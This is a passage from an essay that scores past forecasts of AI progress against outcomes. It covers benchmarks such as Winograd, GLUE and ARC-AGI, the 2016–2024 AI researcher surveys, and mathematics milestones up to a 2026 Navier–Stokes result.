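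The one dated forecast is hard to use as evidence. In June 2018, Anthony's Metaculus question *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* opened, and 77 people answered. Their combined forecast was 88.7%, close to the 90.1% achieved in November 2019. But the question stayed open until May 2020, so forecasters could have updated their answers after seeing that result. Metaculus marked the outcome as ambiguous, probably because the 2016 competition was never repeated.

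Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge met two of its three aims. The questions were easy for people and easy to mark, but a high score did not prove commonsense reasoning. One reason is that word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273 standard sentences. If a tree has crashed through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", it is the roof, because people don't repair fallen trees. Another team found that scores dropped significantly after it corrected for lenient marking, leftover clues and overlap with the training data. The creators had also assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to as well.

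The authors still thought that models able to solve these schemas would probably solve similar ones on other subjects. Their doubts were about the systems of that time, and the experiments on leftover clues covered only systems trained specifically for the task. A forecaster who said in 2016 that no system would reach 90% by 2020 would have been too pessimistic, whatever the score meant, but one who said that machines would still lack common sense in 2020 would, on the authors' account, have been right.

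### WinoGrande, GLUE and SuperGLUE

*WinoGrande* (2019) presented a larger and harder version of the Winograd test. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill instead of a pronoun. The designers then tried to remove every sentence that a machine could solve from word associations, including those too subtle for a person to notice.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains how the filter worked. A language model called RoBERTa first converted each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data to guess the answers from those numbers. If more than 75% of the classifiers got a sentence right, it probably contained a giveaway, and the filter discarded the sentences they got right most often. It repeated the process on the rest until 12,282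 sentences were left.

*WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people scored 94% on WinoGrande and the best system scored 79.1%. Around the same time, systems were passing 90% on the original schemas. RoBERTa reached 90.1% on them in November 2019 after training on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples, and Kocijan and colleagues report that systems with special training eventually came close to human performance on all the tests of this family. The filter therefore kept the test useful for a few more years. But because it removed whatever a 2019 model found easy, it guaranteed a low score in 2019 and did not show how quickly later models would improve.

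GLUE (2018) covered language more broadly. It averaged a system's scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. One task used Winograd schemas, and at first the best language models did no better on it than a program that always gave the most common answer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the field for treating GLUE and its successor as general measures of progress in understanding language.

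*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder set of tasks to succeed GLUE, because systems had overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE little more than a year after its release. The best system tested was almost 20 points behind people. By October 2019, five months later, Google's T5 had narrowed the gap to about one point, and in January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score, 90.3 to 89.8.

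GLUE's designers probably expected slower progress, since people who build a benchmark presumably hope it will last more than a year. Replacing it so soon suggests that they had changed their minds by 2019. But neither GLUE nor its replacement came with a date by which systems would catch up, so one can't calculate the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule, so a machine gains little by memorising old puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and an annual contest, aims for puzzles that are "easy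 for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

ARC-AGI lasted longer than GLUE. In June 2024 the best systems scored 34%, while the ARC Prize Foundation said that people easily scored 85%. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A preview version scored between 75% and 88%, depending on how much computing power it used.

Forecasters had expected this to take longer. On Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), which opened in July 2024, the median forecast was July 2026, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of it happening by June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, so the actual wait from the opening date was about 0.2 times the median forecast. The forecast was clearly too pessimistic, but only four people took part.

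A second question with the same threshold, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had a median forecast of July 2025 around the start of that year, from 11 forecasters. The question was still open in November 2025, so whoever ran it had evidently not accepted o3's result. By then the median had moved to April 2026, although the same result had made forecasters on the first question look too pessimistic.

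When forecasts about the annual contest were wrong, they tended to be too high. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which excluded models like o3. On Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), 45 forecasters together gave a 94% chance that the winner would score between 55% and 70%, and a 2% chance to the correct range, 40% to 55%. They had probably paid more attention to the scores than to the rules. One team scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code, so the prize went to a team that scored 53.5%.

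In mid-December 2024, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 49% chance that someone would score 85% and win the ARC-AGI contest's grand prize by the end of 2025 (*Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*). Nobody won it, though the organisers moved the contest to a harder test in the meantime.

That test was ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but uses rules that are harder for machines to find. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported in May 2025 that the released version of o3 scored 3.0%, while ordinary people averaged 60%. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts. By December the best commercial model had reached 37.6% and the contest winner 24%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The table continues the history, mainly with figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, and includes ARC-AGI-3, which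 came out a year after ARC-AGI-2.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% | Not yet released |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Not yet released |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Not yet released |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | Under 1% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
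| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

No long-range forecast from the spring of 2025 is available to compare with the rise from 3% to 84.6% in nine months. The available dated forecasts looked only a few months ahead and were fairly accurate. In 2025 the 17 participants in Good Judgment Open's question on the contest put 54% on the correct range for the winner's score. In March 2026 Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gave an 18% chance of that happening before April, and in June Claude Fable 5 was still at 89.2%. In mid-2026, 755 forecasters on Metaculus expected a top score of 96.5% by the end of the year. The top score is now 95.8%, but the best systems were already at roughly 90% or above at the time of the forecast, which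 left little room for error.

Contest entries, which still had to run offline, caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 2026 results, and that the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of these systems, which scored 87% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

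### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, then plan how to reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. The designers tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called the benchmark the only general test of AI agents not yet saturated.

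ARC-AGI-3's designers had made one prediction that was specific enough to check. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they expected that even when an AI system solved a game, it might need many more actions than a person. In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it needed fewer than half as many. Of all the beliefs that designers held about their tests, this comes closest to a failed forecast, although it too had no date.

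The September and November results depend heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the adapted one is closer to how people use the models.

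The same forecast could therefore resolve differently depending on whether it is judged by GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted setup or its 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%. Someone who saw scores under 1% in March and forecast 50% by the end of November would have been 50 points too low on the adapted setup and 31 points too low on the standard one.

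## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, scored

The 2016 survey asked machine learning researchers for dates or probabilities for 32 milestones, all chosen before the outcomes were known. People who design hard tests for machines rarely make such forecasts. Two writers scored the researchers' forecasts in 2023, and neither found a clear bias towards optimism or pessimism. The worst errors, which were about mathematics, only became visible later.

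### Who answered, and what they had to forecast

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to take part. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but Grace and colleagues judged these differences small.

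Each respondent saw four milestones drawn at random, so each milestone received between 24 and 52 answers. The milestones ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when each would become "feasible", meaning, as with Go, that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to.

### The two forms of the question

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person answered in the same form throughout, to avoid confusion. Both forms describe how the probability rises over time, so the two groups' answers should have matched, but they often did not.

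The first column of figures below comes from respondents who named years, and the next two come from respondents who gave probabilities. The last column gives the figures Grace and colleagues published after combining both groups.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Combined median, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay with high marks | 7 | 25% | 50% | 9.6 |
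| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | 50% | 11.4 |
| Transcribing speech as well as a typical person | 10 | 65% | 95% | 7.8 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | 20% | 33.8 |
| Theorems publishable in top journals | 50 | 5% | 20% | 43.4 |

For the history essay, the even-odds date was 2023 for one half of the respondents and 2036 for the other. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the survey's most admired forecast looks excellent if judged by the first date and far too pessimistic if judged by the second.

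The size of the gap varied by milestone. For all 13 milestones that the first group expected in less than ten years, the second group's ten-year probabilities implied a later date. The first group's median was exactly ten years for another 15 milestones. The second group gave seven of these less than a 50% chance within ten years, five exactly 50%, and three more than 50%. Levermore also objected to the claim that asking for probabilities always produces later dates, after finding exceptions in a sample of ten tasks.

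To combine the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The result can fall outside the range of the two groups' medians. For publishable theorems, the combined estimate is 43.4 years, although the first group's median was 50 years and the second group's median answer was only a 40% chance within 50 years. This can happen because a minority who expect something soon can shift the averaged curve earlier without shifting the median.

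The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks such mismatches show that many respondents formed their views on the spot. Many of the medians are exactly ten years, which fits this explanation. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Each group's median for a task also comes from only a dozen to about 25 people, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

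### The scoring of 2023

Levermore scored the survey in February 2023, a little over six and a half years after it was done. He used only the respondents who had named years. Since a milestone counted as "feasible" if a lab could achieve it within a year, he compared the milestones that researchers had expected to become feasible within five and a half years with those that labs had publicly achieved a year after that. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones and judged that 10 had been achieved, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

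The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Levermore then tested for bias by making every predicted wait shorter or longer. If the researchers had generally expected progress to be too slow, shortening the waits should have improved their score. Dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, and multiplying by 1.5 worsened it to 0.27 (0.26 in the summary of his article). A factor of 1.2 also worsened the score in both directions. When he randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

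The survey is the best evidence from the period that forecasters did not habitually underestimate AI. Its list of tasks was fixed in advance, so nobody could pick out the surprises afterwards, as people did with quotations about Go.

The score is a blunt instrument, however. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, so a task with a median of ten years and one with a median of fifty both counted as 10% likely. One can rebuild the score from his table and see where the errors lie. Six of the ten milestones he marked as met had a median of ten years, and these six account for about 70% of the total penalty:

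- making a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python programs
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game

By contrast, four milestones had reached or passed their median date without being met. Three were games and the fourth was folding laundry. Levermore also noticed that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The forecasts showed no bias on average because these errors offset each other. Someone who had asked the researchers only about language and coding would have concluded that they were too pessimistic.

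Alexander counted the errors in the same medians and got the same overall result, with six forecasts too early and six too late. This agrees with his table if one ignores misses of a year or less. Three milestones (sorting images into new classes, sorting long lists of numbers, and answering simple factual questions) arrived up to a year after their dates, so a strict count gives nine errors of optimism and six of pessimism. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling" and was particularly impressed that the researchers' 90% dates had failed only once, for the video game Angry Birds. But only three of those dates had passed when he wrote, so having only one failure is not remarkable.

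Alexander and Levermore also scored the survey while many of its forecasts were still open. In Alexander's table, 15 of the 32 milestones had not happened and were not yet due. Levermore's method gave the researchers credit for these. For example, they had said that matching the best Putnam entrants was very unlikely to be feasible by 2022, and their Brier score improved because it had not happened. Nobody could have known in 2023 whether their date of 2051 for that milestone was a good one.

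### Where the graders disagreed

The published verdicts of Levermore and Alexander differ on only one milestone, the history essay. Alexander counted it as met in 2023, exactly on time. Levermore did not, and early evidence was mixed, since one teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays no more than 9 out of 20. The researchers who named years had put the essay's even-odds date just after Levermore's cut-off, so his method gave it a 10% chance. Marking it as met worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, as much as dividing all 32 waits by 1.2 did.

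The speech transcription milestone was hard to score consistently. The task was to transcribe speech as well as a typical person, whatever the speaker's accent and despite background noise. Levermore counted it as achieved. Alexander's first table dates it to 2022, but two later tables in the same article list both it and the video milestone as not yet achieved. If both are unmet, his count of overly pessimistic forecasts falls from six to four.

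The Python milestone required a system to write code for a simple sorting method after being "given" only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Levermore and Alexander both counted the task as done. That is reasonable if "given" refers only to the instructions, but not if it also covers the training data, because a language model trained on public code has seen that method many times.

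None of these disputes would make the 2023 result strong evidence of bias, but they show that two or three judgement calls could have shifted it in either direction.

### The record after ten years

The survey was ten years old in mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published a new scoring of it, so the grades below are new. They cover eight milestones, of which only Angry Birds is a game. The waits are measured from mid-2016. The clearest case is the Putnam.

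The Putnam is a six-hour exam for university students in North America, with 12 problems worth 120 points in total. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported that an open Chinese model had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model may have already seen them.

The December 2025 examination removed that doubt. The start-up Axiom, which builds systems that prove theorems, received the problems from an official proctor as each part began. Its program wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the program solved all 12 problems. A second system, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 11 of them within nine hours. The best student scored 110, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell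 Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), and the median score was 2.

The milestone is best counted as met in December 2025, nine and a half years after the survey. Axiom's program finished only eight problems within the examination time, which would be worth about 80 points, but the milestone's wording includes no time limit, and the survey asked what a top lab could do with up to another year of work. The actual wait was 0.27 times the median forecast of 35 years and 0.28 times the combined one. Another year's delay would have raised the ratio only to 0.3.

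The error was also large when measured by probability. Respondents who named years did not expect the chance to reach 10% until 2031, and those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 5%. One such miss among 32 forecasts would not be surprising, but the researchers made a largely similar error about theorem proving, the milestone they placed furthest away.

The full task was to routinely prove, without help, theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of the proving part, using ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved. The organisers made it nearly certain that the AI systems worked alone. Referees judged some of the proofs essentially publishable, and one, on a problem about random processes, used a new approach that impressed them. No system made real progress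 on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar case, which the referees would have treated as plagiarism if a human had done it.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of her own predictions, reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions that summer with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. In January she had given about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal by the end of the year. By August she considered the prediction beaten "in spirit", although several people told her that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write such a paper.

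AI had therefore met the proving half of the milestone by the summer of 2026, at a ratio of about 0.2. Choosing worthwhile theorems is a separate skill, which a test built from other people's problems does not measure. Even if AI did not meet the other half until 2035, the median forecast of 50 years would still be much too long, with a ratio below 0.4.

Speech transcription is a milder case. The main evidence for dating it to 2022 is OpenAI's Whisper model, released that September. If that date is right, the wait was 6.3 years and the ratio is 0.63 or 0.81, depending on which median is used.

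The other five milestones cannot be dated as firmly, but Levermore and Alexander both judged them unmet in 2023, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be. The Angry Birds forecast was too optimistic whatever has happened since, because the researchers expected a winning program within three or four years and none had appeared after almost seven. Probably few labs tried very hard to build one. Translation cannot have arrived much earlier than forecast. The bestseller forecast was far too pessimistic if a machine has already written one, and otherwise it stays open until the late 2040s.

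| Milestone | Median wait: named years / combined | Evidence | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 35 / 33.8 | Met, December 2025 | 0.27–0.28 | Large error of pessimism |
| Publishable theorems | 50 / 43.4 | Proving part met, summer 2026 | 0.20–0.23 for that part | Large error of pessimism on proving; choosing theorems open |
| Speech transcription | 10 / 7.8 | Met, 2022, though disputed | 0.63–0.81 | Modest error of pessimism |
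| Translation as good as an untrained bilingual's | 7 / 8 | Unmet in early 2023 | At least 0.84 | On time or late |
| Angry Birds | 4 / 3 | Unmet in early 2023 | At least 1.7 | Error of optimism |
| Top 40 song | 10 / 11.4 | Unmet in early 2023 | At least 0.59 | No grade |
| 5 km race against the fastest runners | 10 / 11.8 | Unmet in early 2023 | At least 0.57 | No grade |
| Bestselling novel or story | 30 / 33 | Unmet in early 2023 | At most 0.35 if already met | No grade |

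The researchers' errors about mathematics are much larger than any the graders could see in 2023, when most of the milestones that had come early had taken five or six years instead of ten. In 2016 only four of the 32 milestones had a median date after 2030, and two of those were the Putnam and publishable theorems. The researchers thus made their biggest mistakes about the tasks they considered hardest, and mistakes about those tasks also take the longest to detect.

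The tenth anniversary also allows a rough check on the total. The ten-year chances from the respondents who gave probabilities add up to about 13 milestones by mid-2026. For the respondents who named years, drawing straight lines between the points they gave yields about 18. Alexander's 11 milestones and the Putnam make 12. A count for 2026 would also have to include any that labs have achieved since 2023 among the other 20, which include translation, reading aloud like a voice actor and recognising an object from a single picture. Two more would take the total past 13, and seven more would take it past 18. The respondents who gave probabilities were therefore probably too pessimistic overall, while those who named years may have been about right or somewhat too optimistic.

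## The researcher surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team at AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey using identically worded questions. AI had already met some of the milestones and met several more within months, so one can compare the new answers with both events and the 2016 answers. Alexander, who had found no consistent bias in the 2016 forecasts, found the 2022 ones much too pessimistic. His verdict holds up well for language tasks. In mathematics, the 2022 respondents did better than those of 2016, but respondents to the December 2024 survey made a larger error than either group.

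### Nine milestones early and none late

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey collected answers from 738 researchers who had recently published at the same two conferences used for the 2016 survey. The survey team kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought AI had achieved them. By Alexander's figures, only about 45 of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. Changes between the 2016 and 2022 results therefore mostly reflect differences between the two groups, and are weak evidence of whether individuals changed their minds.

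Alexander again used the answers of respondents who had named years. By his count, AI had met nine of the 32 milestones when he wrote in 2023, all of them before the 2022 respondents' median dates and eight before the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. The table shows seven of the nine and three milestones still unmet in 2023.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | What happened |
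|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Met, 2019 |
| Sorting images into new classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | Met, 2021 |
| Simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Met, 2021 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | Met, 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met, 2022 |
| Explaining moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | Met, 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met, 2023 |
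| Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | Met, December 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Proving part met, summer 2026 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 |

The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The absence of late milestones at that point is therefore uninformative. The dates for Angry Birds and StarCraft (2025) have since passed, and both forecasts were too optimistic if no program has met those milestones as worded.

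The eight milestones that arrived very early are better evidence. If respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before their 10% dates, but eight did so within about a year of the survey. However, ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones, so the eight were not all separate surprises.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a little under four months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected the five milestones it reached to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Those waits match those of five tasks in Alexander's table: sorting long lists of numbers, answering simple factual questions, answering open-ended ones, answering questions that have no definite answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. If the actual waits are measured from the middle of the survey, their ratios to the forecast waits run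 from about 0.04 to 0.1, well below the roughly 0.2 for the worst forecast of 2016. Strictly speaking, the right answer under the survey's definition of "feasible" was zero years.

Some of these verdicts are generous, and a stricter judge could remove a few milestones from Alexander's list, but that would only leave those forecasts unresolved.

The respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the order in which AI reached the milestones. They expected the Angry Birds milestone first, but AI had still not reached it.

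### Whether the milestones already met confused people

The list included poker, image sorting and simple Python programs, although by Alexander's dating AI had achieved all three before the survey began. Respondents still predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus appeared to have reached it.

Alexander considers a kinder explanation, that people who see an old achievement on a forecasting survey may assume they have misunderstood the question and that it must refer to something harder. A few people answered zero, but most may have felt that this could not be the intended answer.

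He tests this with the five ChatGPT milestones. Nobody had publicly met them when the survey went out, so they should have been no more confusing than any other task. Respondents still predicted they would take four to ten years, about the same as other hard problems. Confusion about old achievements therefore cannot explain most of the error.

Respondents' ignorance of existing systems may explain some of the gap between their forecasts and Alexander's dates, and so may a strict reading of the tasks. A respondent who knew about Pluribus could still have said 2027 for the World Series of Poker, because Pluribus had played only with equal stacks. Similarly, someone could deny that ChatGPT answered factual questions "better than an expert" in 2022, because it invented facts. Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what the tasks required, which Alexander's test cannot separate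 from a mistake about the speed of progress.

### The same distance whatever the year

Alexander's own explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years rather than a date. He starts from a joke named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that transformative AI always seems to be thirty years off. Survey answers may follow a similar pattern over shorter periods. In any year, a respondent might say "six years" to convey that a problem is hard but not hopeless and that they believe in the people working on it. If a machine then does the task in 2023, respondents who said "six years" in 2016 will look much better at forecasting than those who said it in 2022, though both groups reasoned the same way.

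Forecast dates slipped by a median of three years between the surveys. They would all have slipped by six years if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and not at all if respondents had kept to fixed dates.

In Alexander's table, 27 of the 32 dates moved later. Seven of them moved by six years or more, so those tasks seemed at least as far away in 2022 as they had in 2016. Eight other tasks had a median of exactly ten years in 2016 and exactly five in 2022, so their dates slipped by one year while the expected wait halved. The most common median was ten years in 2016, with 15 tasks, and five years in 2022, with 16. Respondents in both surveys seem to have favored round numbers.

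The respondents of 2022 drastically cut the most distant forecasts of 2016. In Alexander's table, the median wait fell from 50 years to 15 for publishable theorems, from 35 to 5 for the Putnam, and from 30 to 10 for a bestselling novel. Alexander also writes that respondents in both surveys put the hard-sounding tasks about fifty years away, which his table contradicts for 2022.

The 2022 survey's shorter forecasts for mathematics were more accurate than those of 2016, though still too pessimistic. Axiom's program met the Putnam milestone about three and a half years after the 2022 survey, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is roughly 0.7, compared with 0.27 for the 2016 forecast. The 2022 forecast missed by about a year and a half, and the 2016 forecast by 25 years. For the proving half of the theorem milestone, the ratio is about 0.27, compared with 0.2. Alexander could not have known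 this in 2023, when both milestones were unmet. Overall, the 2022 survey was more accurate than the 2016 survey on the tasks that had looked furthest away, but less accurate on those that language models were about to take over.

A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that a milestone is the same number of years away. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a task has a 10% chance of being solved in any given year, with no gradual progress beforehand. The chance that it is still unsolved after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after about six and a half years. As long as the task stays unsolved and nothing new is learned, the forecaster should keep giving a median of six and a half years. Letting the date slip was reasonable for laundry folding, which had stayed out of reach, but not for writing and answering questions, because language models had improved enormously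 between 2016 and 2022 and the forecast dates should have moved much closer.

Many researchers may not have seen progress accelerate in their own areas. Grace and colleagues asked them whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% said the second half and 10% the first. In 2022, 56% said the second half and 18% the first. The smaller majority reporting acceleration in 2022 fits with forecasts that failed to shorten much.

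Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that forecasts for several near-term milestones had shortened since 2016. This finding and Alexander's own three-year median count against a strict version of his explanation, because researchers did respond to progress, though by less than it warranted.

### After ChatGPT

Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. They invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses. Each task got around 250 estimates, far more than in 2016, so chance had much less influence on the results. Researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the others, so adding them does not explain the changes.

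For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the even-odds date moved earlier in 21 cases and later in 11. The average shift was 1.0 years earlier. Since the surveys were about fifteen months apart, the average expected wait had shrunk by more than two years. It had taken the six years before that to shorten the median wait by three. (The date for HLMI moved much further, from 2060 to 2047.)

Yet most of the predicted dates were still later than those researchers had given in 2016, before they had used large language models. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the dates for 15 had moved later and only three had moved earlier.

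Some of that reversal probably comes from the method. The curves that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers start at the time of the survey, so the combined date can never be in the past. The 2016 respondents had expected winning programs for Angry Birds and poker around 2020, so the dates from the 2023 survey had to be later, whatever anyone answered. The combined forecast was also bound to be wrong for any milestone AI had already met.

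As in 2016, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied later dates than those who named years. Alexander based his verdict on the 2022 survey on the answers of people who named years, so he probably understated how pessimistic the whole group was.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks to the list. Respondents gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do some of them, such as building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model without help. They expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included one of the new tasks, solving a Millennium Prize problem.

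### Forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem

In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the respondents' median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems was about 2054, close to thirty years after the survey. The institute had named seven such problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

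Other forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. In 2025 its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% around 2038. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more for 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

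Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was quite likely by 2030, joined the panel that August. He usually expected faster progress than the other members, but he put the chance of a solved Millennium problem by December 2027 at only 7%. He says he did not expect AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, as quickly as it did. He also thought that a machine might solve such problems and still be far from original insights. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

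### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the six remaining problems. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth a flow, so a breakdown would have to overcome it. The official problem lists four statements, two that solutions stay smooth and two that they can fail, and proving any one of them settles it.

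OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can fail. It describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force and forms a vortex, which spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The central region shrinks fast enough to keep the total energy finite. The hard part was making the terms in the equations grow without limit while nearly cancelling one another, so that the external force stays smooth and the fluid's own motion causes the breakdown.

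About 10,000 AI agents, using a model that OpenAI had not released, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. OpenAI's staff steered the search but did not supply the proof. They assigned separate groups of agents to each version of the problem, moved agents over from other problems after a smaller team of agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the mathematicians' direction. That degree of autonomy is enough to meet the milestone, because the survey question left people to choose a famous problem and divide up the work.

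The wait from the December 2024 survey was about 1.7 years, while the median forecast was more than 29. The ratio of actual to forecast wait was roughly 0.06, lower than for either of the 2016 mathematics milestones. The error of almost 28 years was slightly larger than the 25-year error on the Putnam, even though the researchers made this forecast after ChatGPT's release and had eight more years of progress to learn from.

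The panel's error was smaller but still large. A 20% chance by the end of 2030 is about 4% a year if spread evenly, and the event came within roughly a year. An expert who gave 81% by 2040 may have made little or no mistake, since a forecast for 2040 doesn't imply a definite probability for 2026. Todd's 7% is easier to judge because its deadline was close. It adds 0.86 to a Brier score, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

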